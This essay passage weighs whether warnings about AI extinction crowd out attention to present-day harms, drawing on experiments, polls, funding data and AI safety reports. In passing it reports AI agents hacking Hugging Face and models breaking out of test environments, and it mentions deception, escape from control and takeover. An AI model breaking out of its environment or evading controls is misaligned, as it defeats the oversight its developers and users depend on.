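| Money and research | Funders or researchers move from present-day harms to existential risk |
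| Policy | Legislators drop, delay or weaken laws on present-day harms because existential risk takes up their time |

Each test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a falling share of coverage is not enough to show that one concern has crowded out the other. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles about AI in a month, 18 on present-day harms and two on extinction. After a warning about extinction, it publishes 60 in a month, half on each. The share on present-day harms has dropped from 90% to 50%, but the number has risen from 18 to 30. The warning has crowded out articles on present-day harms only if the newspaper would otherwise have published more than 30 of them.

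A front page has room for only a few stories, so a story about AI causing human extinction must displace another. The displaced story could be about a tax bill or a football result rather than another harm from AI.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

Researchers have tested the claim about public concern most carefully. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

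Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

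Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

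| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
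| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven changes were increases. Only one of those increases is statistically clear, so the experiments don't show that such headlines make people worry more about bias or misinformation. In all four groups of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

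The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. This may be a contrast effect, since a biased loan decision may seem less important to somebody who has just read about the end of humanity. The drop did not recur in the third study, which deserves more weight because it was larger and asked each participant about every outcome, whereas the second asked about one randomly chosen outcome of each kind. The third study's margin of error still allows for a drop of nearly 0.2 points, so the experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

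Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", which leaves open that it could do so in some circumstances.

One such circumstance is repetition. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, so their answers are weak evidence of what months of coverage would do. They also gave ratings, which allowed them to rate every harm as serious. A person who rates both extinction and bias at nine out of ten may still write to her representative about only one of them.

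The control group creates a less obvious problem because its members read nothing. Comparing them with the extinction group shows the effect of adding extinction stories to what people read, but critics often fear that these stories replace others. If an editor drops an article on deepfakes to run one on superintelligence, the dropped article can't raise readers' concern, even if the new one doesn't reduce it. To test this, we would need to compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms and know how often editors make such swaps.

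The experiments also tell us nothing directly about editors, funders or legislators, who have to divide limited space, money and time.

### Money and policy after 2023

In late 2023 Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, checked data on policy, Google searches and funding for signs that concern about existential risk was crowding out concern about other AI harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues rely on this check when they conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

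Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after existential risk received a burst of attention that spring. Grunewald also used a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero, with exceptions in both directions. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

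The model assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search. This is doubtful, since a new product or a lawsuit could easily have affected both, and Grunewald admitted that the model was inaccurate.

The funding data also showed no decline. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the burst of attention. The Ford Foundation was also an established supporter of AI ethics, so it was among the funders least likely to switch to existential risk.

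President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, fits the distraction claim better, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald replied that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits spend little time on the loss of local habitats. This explanation is reasonable, but ministers who attended the two-day summit still had less time for other work.

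President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and data from a few months in 2023 can't show what happened to budgets in 2025 or 2026.

Swoboda and colleagues break the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from current harms into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, more corporate talk about the future, and more bills about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from current harms.

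Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, just as warnings of extinction became common. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both than that one caused the other.

Their best evidence on policy comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. Concern about catastrophe did not stop the deepfake bills. But the example doesn't show how much time legislators spent on the vetoed bill, or whether they would otherwise have passed another law on hiring software.

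Newsom's veto also suggests that crowding out can work in the opposite direction, with concern about ordinary systems impeding a law about extreme harms. People who warn about distraction rarely consider this possibility. One of Newsom's reasons for the veto was that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might prove just as disruptive. He also worried about burdening the state's AI companies, so his concern about smaller models may not have been decisive.

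Swoboda and colleagues are not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. But Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic who regards AI as a "normal technology", now holds a similar view. In response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper, he said that he had been wrong about distraction, and that the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's influence on policy even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

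There is less evidence on whether safety research displaces ethics research. The co-authorship study found about as many ethics papers as safety papers, but that count cannot show how many ethics papers there would have been if fewer people had gone into safety.

### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention than Hoes and Gilardi could create in an experiment. On 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might kill everyone before the decade ended. Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon gave interviews the day he posted, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

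Forlini called Coxon's post the first AI warning to go truly mainstream, partly because a friend who reports on arts and culture had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse. She complained that Coxon didn't say what to do, since he named no dangerous project, gave no examples of negligence and proposed no law.

Her explanation of why the post spread counts slightly against the distraction claim. She mentions the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, but also growing anxiety about jobs and data centres' energy use. If she is right, worry about present-day harms helped a warning about extinction to spread.

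According to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), Coxon said that AI was safe for people to use today but might threaten humanity as it became more powerful. A warning that includes this reassurance could plausibly make people less worried about chatbots or fraud, even if an ordinary extinction headline doesn't.

Eight weeks later, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained about the result. Asked about the researchers raising the alarm in an Axios interview, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he said that people should "obviously" worry about an apocalypse, but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things that were already going to happen. He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers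 instead of replacing them. He also wanted more thought given to schools, which AI was damaging even though it might become a tutor for everyone.

Mollick offered no figures, and Forlini's account of the coverage was a reporter's impression. To test Mollick's complaint, someone would have to count stories about AI and jobs before and after 8 September and compare the total with the earlier trend. He may well be right about newspapers, or about his conversations with executives and policymakers. The available data cover public opinion, where his complaint looks weaker.

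Before Coxon's post, Americans were more worried about everyday harms than about extinction. In March 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. These questions were about all technology, not just AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, describe a long rise in concern about AI. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that 71% of Americans in June expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Worry about jobs therefore grew while warnings of extinction were common.

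After the post, fear of extinction was widespread. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll of 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. YouGov's figure was 41%, but the two polls asked different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that Coxon made people more afraid.

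The most useful comparison is between two Quinnipiac University polls that asked the same question. The later one, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the March survey of the same name. If the coverage had distracted people from everyday harms, this figure should have fallen. The test is rough, because general anxiety about AI could have pushed the figure up while distraction pushed it down, and a question about daily life does not measure concern about fraud or discrimination specifically.

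Quinnipiac also asked people what worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous AI agents. Even after weeks of news about rogue machines, more people worried about misuse, although some may have been thinking of engineered pandemics rather than scams. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar mixture of concerns in September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and many were also concerned about jobs.

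According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction replaced other fears, liberals should now be relatively unworried about other AI harms. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. But that question covered every kind of AI risk, so fear of extinction may account for much of the gap.

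People can also be concerned about a harm without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted around the start of June. 27% thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. With only two choices, naming one issue meant leaving out another. But so few voters named AI that fear of extinction could not have taken much priority away from AI's other harms at that point. It would be more useful for pollsters to measure whether that changed after September than whether people are worried.

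### Measures that serve both concerns

If one law reduces two risks, legislators can pass it without deciding which risk matters more. Several common proposals are of this kind.

| Measure | Use against present-day harms | Use against existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which products are hurting people | Gives early evidence of systems that evade controls |
| Outside audits | Can find discrimination that a company missed or hid | Can check what a company says about its most capable models |
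| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Makes carelessness expensive |
| Testing before release | Catches biased or unreliable answers | Can reveal an ability to deceive people or attack networks |

Liability is the remedy that works least evenly across the two kinds of harm. A woman unfairly rejected by a hiring tool can sue, and the prospect of many such suits gives the seller a reason to test its software. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or pay. Even after a smaller disaster, a company could not lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Liability can still help indirectly, because a company that has to pay for its AI agents' small break-ins has a reason to prevent larger ones.

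The other measures do not entirely remove the need for weights. Suppose a law gives an outside auditor ten days with each new model. Checking whether the model treats job applicants fairly takes six days, and checking whether it can help somebody make a pathogen takes eight. Even if everyone supported the law, the auditor has to leave something out. People may disagree about what to leave out, but that is a smaller disagreement than whether to have audits at all, and four more days per model would end it.

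### Open-weight models

Some measures help with one concern and hurt the other, so a bigger budget is not enough to address both. The clearest example is a limit on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers the model learns in training), it cannot take them back, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

A government might consider forbidding companies to publish the weights of their most capable models. Someone worried about existential risk would have good reasons to support this. A small group could use a downloaded model to design a pathogen without any company noticing, and if a model turned out to be badly misaligned, nobody could switch off every copy.

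Someone worried about present-day harms has good reasons to oppose restrictions on open-weight models. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model for bias without asking its developer's permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patients' records private. Small companies can build products without paying a larger rival, which makes it harder for a few firms to dominate.

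But people on the same side also have reasons to disagree with each other. Downloadable image models make sexual deepfakes easier to produce, because no company can refuse the request. Safety researchers study open-weight models to learn how AI systems work internally. And anyone who fears a permanent concentration of power should hesitate before letting only a handful of companies have the best AI.

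An invented calculation shows why weights matter here. Suppose that publishing a certain model would save 500 lives through cheaper medical tools, but might also enable a pandemic that would kill ten million people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if the chance of the pandemic is

500/10,000,000 = 1 in 20,000.

Someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in 1,000 should want to stop publication of a model's weights, while someone who puts it at one in a million should allow publication. No decision can satisfy both, because the weights must be either published or withheld.

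Compromises can reduce the conflict. The developer could let hospitals and bias researchers use the model under supervision, or wait a year until better defences against pathogens existed. These options save some of the 500 lives and avoid some of the danger. But supervised access depends on the developer's permission, and many supporters of open weights object to that.

### Computing thresholds

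Rules that apply only above a computing threshold seem to divide the two concerns just as sharply. Such a rule covers a model if training it took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a company used 10²¹ to train its hiring tool. The tool is below the threshold by a factor of 100,000, so the rule does not cover it, however many applicants it wrongly rejects. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover a huge number of harmless programs.

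People worried about existential risk like computation thresholds because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and because only a few rich companies can afford the largest training runs, so the rule doesn't affect small firms. But the rule can become outdated even for its own purpose. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will have an equally capable successor in two years that takes about a ninth as many, and the rule will no longer cover it.

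Newsom was right that small models can do serious harm, but this is a weak argument against regulating large ones. A size threshold conflicts with protection from biased hiring tools only if legislators adopt it in place of other rules, and they could also regulate hiring software of any size. Sætra and Danaher note that the EU's AI Act bases its rules largely on where people use a system, and they agree with critics that this is not enough. Rules about use can cover hiring tools but could miss a very capable general model that has no fixed use yet, which a threshold can cover.

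Work on the two kinds of harm still competes for staff and time. A regulator with 50 inspectors can't send all of them to both the largest AI developers and the thousands of employers that use hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that a law could, in principle, place duties on companies only once AI reached some future level of ability. If a legislature passed such a law and then considered its work on AI finished, it would have let concern about existential risk displace concern about present harms.

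So the weight given to existential risk matters much less for audits than for open-weight models, and for thresholds it matters mostly when a government writes its budget. People could avoid much of the argument about distraction by first saying which measure they are arguing about.

### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that the two camps cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement". The idea comes from law, where people who disagree about basic principles often still agree on a particular result. For example, one voter may want to protect a species because God created it and another because it attracts tourists, but both can vote for the same nature reserve.

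Applied to AI, the proposal would let an ethics researcher and a safety researcher support the same law on outside audits, the first to find discrimination and the second to find signs of deception. Sætra and Danaher mention audits and bans on military uses of AI as areas where such an agreement might work. Public support for independent safety standards already looks a bit like such an agreement. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet these standards even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac did not specify which dangers the standards should address, so people with different fears could all say yes.

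That vagueness is also the main objection. An agreement that leaves out the reasons gives no guidance to someone who has to fill in the details, such as the auditor with ten days for fourteen days of work. It can also collapse if one side gets what it wants early. If a government made auditors test only for dangerous capabilities, the ethics researcher would have helped pass a law that did nothing for her cause, and would be foolish to cooperate again. Stix and Maas accept that such agreements can be brittle and are at best a stopgap. A coalition can protect itself by writing both purposes into the law and giving each a minimum share of the auditors' time. But negotiating that share means arguing about weights after all, and on open-weight models there may be no shared policy to negotiate.

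### Ordinary risk analysis

Sætra and Danaher want the two camps to argue openly about how much weight to give each kind of harm, with methods that companies already use. They point out that large organisations routinely plan for unlikely disasters and common problems at the same time. A chemical company, for instance, may face spills this year and the eventual end of demand for its products, and a competent board does not dismiss concern about one as a distraction from the other.

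One analysis places some AI risks on a matrix of likelihood and impact, stressing that the placements are only illustrations. The matrix lists extinction caused by runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact, and discrimination as extremely likely but lower in impact. The analysis then applies two principles: proportionality, meaning that the effort spent on a risk should reflect its level, and alignment, meaning that the responses to different risks should fit together. An organisation can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else, or terminate the activity that causes it. Someone could therefore accept that extinction is possible and still argue for tolerating the risk for now.

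This would improve many of the arguments about distraction. A critic who says that existential risk gets too much attention would have to say how likely she thinks it is and how scarce attention is. A supporter would have to say what he wants to terminate or treat, and what he would give up to do so. Sætra and Danaher also warn against both overlooking a real danger, which is what the Center for AI Safety fears, and inventing an imaginary one, which is what its critics fear.

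Risk matrices have the technical faults that Cox identified, but a deeper objection is that the two AI camps, unlike the chemical company's executives, share no employer, accounts or board that could settle their dispute. Some critics also reject the idea that risk analysis is neutral. They think that deciding which dangers belong on the matrix is already a political act, and that including extinction gives the people who worry about it the standing they want. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who said that people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" of those who work on current harms. They doubt that critics like her would agree to fill in a matrix with the other camp.

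Though Bender's suspicion of some people may be justified, it doesn't show that the danger is small. Risk analysis can still help people in neither camp, including most legislators and nearly all readers, but it can't supply the probability of extinction. Someone who puts that probability at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million will fill in the same matrix differently, and they will learn only where they disagree.

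## How published overviews divide their space among harms

Anyone who writes an overview of AI harms weighs them against each other, even without giving probabilities, by giving some a section, some a sentence and some nothing. Four published overviews divide their space very differently. Two are editions of the International AI Safety Report, which governments started at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The others are a database of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie. The four are not independent of each other, because the computer scientist Stephen Casper worked on both editions and on the database, and Grey and Segerie cite the database several times.

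### The 2026 safety report

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues group risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, in which widespread use of AI disrupts society even if no particular system fails. Existential risk has no heading of its own and comes up mainly under loss of control, which they treat as a malfunction and discuss right after unreliable systems, such as chatbots that invent facts. This makes some sense, because developers usually intend neither kind of failure. But it could lead a reader to think of an AI takeover as a severe software bug, so they have to explain that loss of control would require far greater capabilities than today's failures do.

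Of the 52 pages on risks, malicious use takes up 26 and loss of control eight, or about 15%. Malicious use covers four sections, with five pages on scams and other criminal content and seven each on manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is a single section, the longest of the eight in the chapter, so the difference in total pages doesn't necessarily mean that the writers were three times as worried about misuse.

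That lead doesn't mean much either. The sections are all five to eight pages long, probably in part because they share a template that covers updates since the last edition, gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. A shared template helps readers find things, but it also pushes very different risks towards the same length.

Many readers will see only the three-page executive summary, which gives each of the eight risks one short paragraph. According to the paragraph on loss of control, AI systems might operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, but current systems lack the capabilities for this. The paragraph does not mention extinction, so these readers would not learn that some of the experts whose work the report covers think everyone could die.

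Extinction first comes up in the box of key points that opens the section on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write there that some experts find it credible that outcomes could be as severe as humanity's marginalisation or extinction. They add that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be.

### How scope settles the proportions

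Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was broader. Page counts in the table run from the start of one section to the start of the next.

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Share | Pages in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 26 | 27% | 26 | 50% |
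| Loss of control | 10 | 10% | 8 | 15% |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 4% | 5 | 10% |
| Jobs | 9 | 9% | 5 | 10% |
| Human autonomy | No section | 0% | 7 | 13% |
| Bias | 8 | 8% | No section | 0% |
| Environment | 11 | 11% | No section | 0% |
| Privacy and copyright | 10 | 10% | No section | 0% |
| Unequal access to AI research, and market concentration | 9 | 9% | No section | 0% |
| Open-weight models | 8 | 8% | Moved to another chapter | 0% |
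| Chapter title page | 1 | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| Total | 96 | | 52 | |

Malicious use has 26 pages in both editions, but its share rose from 27% to 50% because the total shrank. The section on loss of control became two pages shorter, yet its share rose by about half. The environment had more pages than loss of control in 2025 but had no section in 2026.

Nearly all of this follows from the list of subjects. If the 2026 edition had kept the 29 pages on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, the chapter would have had 81 pages, and loss of control would have taken up 8 of them, or just under 10%, almost exactly its share in 2025. The average section barely changed, from 6.7 pages for each of 13 risks to 6.4 pages for each of eight. When sections are about equally long, a risk's share depends mostly on how many other risks are on the list, which the writers decide before they start drafting.

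The *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to concentrate on questions where the science is thinnest, since policymakers have the most trouble deciding when to act on those. It left out wider concerns such as fairness and privacy partly because other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel, were expected to cover them. A footnote explains the change. The narrower scope doesn't imply that bias had become less important, but people will cite the report as a general account of AI harms, and somebody who reads it that way could easily conclude that the world's experts no longer worry about discrimination.

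Both editions also cover only general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. Some of the best-documented cases of discrimination by software therefore fall outside the scope of even the broader edition, which has eight pages on bias. These cases include the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles and the health algorithm that directed care away from Black patients.

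The share of pages on present-day harms fell between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the size of the drop depends on which harms are counted. The 2025 edition describes scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations as already well established. The sections on these harms take up 22 of its 96 pages, or 23%. Only two of those sections remain in the 2026 edition, where they take up 10 of 52 pages, or 19%. Data centres were also already using large amounts of energy and water in 2025, and if the pages on the environment are included, the share fell from 34% to 19%.

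The two editions also describe the experts' disagreement differently. In the 2025 summary, Bengio describes three opinions about loss of control within the next several years. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some think its probability is modest but its severity justifies attention. The 2026 edition has only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who think it likely enough to merit attention. The second group could include both someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone like Paul Christiano, who warned in November 2026 of a high risk of a takeover within three years.

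The older wording is better on this point because it shows that some experts expect the outcome. The newer wording gives readers something to investigate, because Bengio and colleagues add that the disagreement about the overall risk comes from disagreements about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. Neither edition gives the number of experts who hold each opinion, so "some" could mean three people or half the field.

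This vagueness probably comes from having so many contributors, who are unlikely to all agree on a number. The 2026 writing group included Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who developed the accumulative account of existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton was a senior adviser, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts.

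### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A writer who distrusts a single committee's choice of subjects might instead count what others have included. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible. It draws 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (structured lists of AI risks) that met its criteria, and sorts those that could be classified into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A second scheme classifies the same risks by cause, such as whether a human or an AI system was responsible.

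Two domains each appear in more than 75% of the frameworks: the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and only two documents (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20.

Existential risk is not one of the 24 subdomains. The closest one covers AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals or values. An engineered pandemic would come under weapons and mass harm, and a permanent dictatorship would probably come under the subdomain for centralisation of power and unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Slattery and colleagues sort harms by type, not severity, so one subdomain can include both minor and catastrophic harms.

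The three quarters of frameworks that mention AI safety may not all treat existential risk as a serious concern, because that domain also includes software that is unreliable or hard to explain. A framework could count towards the 75% if the only safety problem it mentioned was a medical program that made errors on blurry scans.

Counts of mentions are also a poor measure of importance because they depend on how finely people divide their lists. Slattery and colleagues put fraud, blackmail, student plagiarism and humiliating sexual images into one subdomain, but divide discrimination and toxic content into three. Counting subdomains would therefore make discrimination and toxic content seem three times as important as those four other harms combined. Splitting the fraud subdomain into four would reverse the order, even though the harms themselves would be unchanged.

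A few very detailed frameworks can distort a count of individual risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, an average of 18 per framework. Nine more frameworks added roughly 600 categories in April 2025, an average of 67 each, and another nine added only about 200 that December. If one very detailed framework had focused on copyright, copyright would have ranked much higher. Counting frameworks instead of individual risks avoids this distortion, so the percentages are more useful than the total of 1,725.

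The choice of documents introduces a different bias. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded any document about a single category of risk. That would rule out a monograph on loss of control or a study of how facial recognition fails darker-skinned people. The counts therefore omit much of the specialised work by both AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Slattery and colleagues also excluded anything not in English.

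Many frameworks omit a risk because it is outside their subject. Thirteen of the 74 documents are about large language models, and a list of chatbot risks has little reason to include autonomous weapons. Authors also read one another's lists. If one influential framework includes environmental harm and ten later ones follow it, the count rises by eleven, although perhaps only one group thought hard about the question. Slattery and colleagues hope their review will reduce this duplication.

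They acknowledge the database's biggest limitation, which is that it does not record how likely or severe any risk is. Saeri and colleagues asked experts in a Delphi study to rate the same 24 subdomains, partly to fill this gap.

The repository is much better as a checklist. A writer who has planned an overview can check it against the 24 subdomains and notice that she has left out, say, people's growing dependence on AI for decisions. The repository can also show what many writers overlook. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by cause, 62% arise after an AI system is in use and only 13% before. They warn that concentrating on the later stage might hide dangers that arise during development. That warning looks sensible now that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of test environments.

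### The AI Risk Spectrum

Early in their chapter, Grey and Segerie set out a scale from small harms to extinction, as the title suggests, but they organise the rest by cause. After 12 pages on dangerous capabilities such as deception and self-replication, they devote 20 pages to misuse, 14 to misalignment and 14 to systemic risks. The systemic part covers mass unemployment and the spread of false information, but also the permanent lock-in of today's values.

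Grey and Segerie give harms to individuals and local communities a single paragraph in their six-page section on severity, noting that a public database has recorded more than 1,000 incidents. A longer, optional note covers futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, possibly among digital minds. They then explain that the rest of the chapter concentrates on developments that might become catastrophic or existential.

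Present-day harms reappear later, but largely to show how existing trends could get worse. Grey and Segerie say in their abstract that they will connect today's risks to plausible catastrophes. This approach has an advantage over the safety report's separate sections, because readers can see how a familiar problem might grow into an unfamiliar one. A student who knows that a program can exploit a loophole in a video game will more easily understand why researchers worry about the same behaviour in a far more capable system.

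A chapter about escalation can make a harm seem to matter only because of what it might lead to. Suppose a lender's software rejects a woman because of where she lives. In such a chapter, her rejection is an early sign that institutions are handing over decisions to machines, but the rejection would be just as unfair if AI never improved again. Readers who know the subject only from this chapter could also conclude that most people who study AI harms work on catastrophes, although the co-authorship study found about as many ethics papers as safety papers.

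Grey and Segerie say little about the dispute over emphasis. They write that some researchers favour preventing unlikely disasters alongside current harms because it is impossible to learn from an existential catastrophe. They acknowledge in one sentence that people disagree about the right balance and refer readers to two public debates, but they don't explain either side's reasons. This is a weakness in a textbook, though it would be a bigger one in a work that claimed to cover all AI harms equally.

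### The four layouts compared

| | Bengio, 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Slattery and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose AI, with both established and possible harms | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Any risk in a broad published framework | Mainly catastrophic and existential outcomes |
| Grouping | By cause | By cause | By type of harm, and separately by cause | By cause, with a separate scale of severity |
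| Place of existential risk | Under loss of control, among malfunctions | Under loss of control, among malfunctions | No category of its own | Top of the severity scale, and a theme throughout |
| Space for the closest category | Loss of control: 10 of 96 pages | Loss of control: 8 of 52 pages | Conflicting AI goals: 1 of 24 subdomains | Misalignment: 14 of the 48 pages on causes |
| Disagreement | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | Not covered | One sentence on the balance of attention |

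The category closest to existential risk takes up about 4% of the repository's subdomains, 10% and 15% of the two safety reports' pages on risks, and 29% of Grey and Segerie's pages on causes. The repository is a catalogue and Grey and Segerie's work is part of a course on AI safety, so a fair comparison would have to start from each work's purpose. The figures do not show that Grey and Segerie think existential risk is seven times as important as Slattery and colleagues do.

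A reader who relied on only one of the four could still get a distorted picture. The 2025 edition makes loss of control look like one of a dozen or so problems, about as big as energy use. In the 2026 edition, the main danger seems to be criminals and hostile states. The repository makes all 24 subdomains look equal because each gets one line in the same table. Unlike the World Internet Conference's grid, none of the four arranges harms by how soon people need to respond.

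### What page counts miss

The share of pages on existential risk depends on which sections are counted. In the 2026 edition, the eight pages on loss of control are the most obvious to include. Bengio and colleagues limit that section mostly to active loss of control and cover the passive kind, in which people rely on AI too much, partly in the seven pages on human autonomy. Someone who fears engineered pandemics would also count the seven pages on biological and chemical weapons, which brings the total to 22 of 52 pages, or 42%.

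A stricter reader could count less of the document as being about existential risk. The section on loss of control mentions human extinction only twice, and most of its eight pages cover what models can do, how they behave in tests and how researchers try to detect misalignment, which would be worth knowing even if extinction were impossible. A reader could therefore defensibly say that the document gives existential risk two sentences, 15% of its pages on risks or 42% of them.

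The chapter on managing risks makes counting harder still. It has about 50 pages on measures such as testing, safeguards and incident reporting, nearly as many as the chapter on risks. A test for dangerous capabilities might prevent a cyberattack next month or a takeover in five years, so the pages on such tests can't sensibly be assigned to either harm.

Length also depends on how much explanation a subject needs, which makes it a poor measure of importance. Of their 20 pages on misuse, Grey and Segerie give eight to adversarial attacks, in which people trick or corrupt AI systems, and three to biological weapons. Adversarial attacks probably get more space because they come in several technical varieties, each of which takes a while to describe, whereas biological weapons need less explanation because most readers already know what a pandemic is.

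A page count also doesn't capture tone, and a long, measured discussion could leave a reader less worried than a short, alarming one. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a hypothesised scenario and stress that current systems could not cause it. Grey and Segerie say that misalignment risks "aren't science fiction" and illustrate their section on severity with a scorecard in which no AI company earns better than a D for existential safety.

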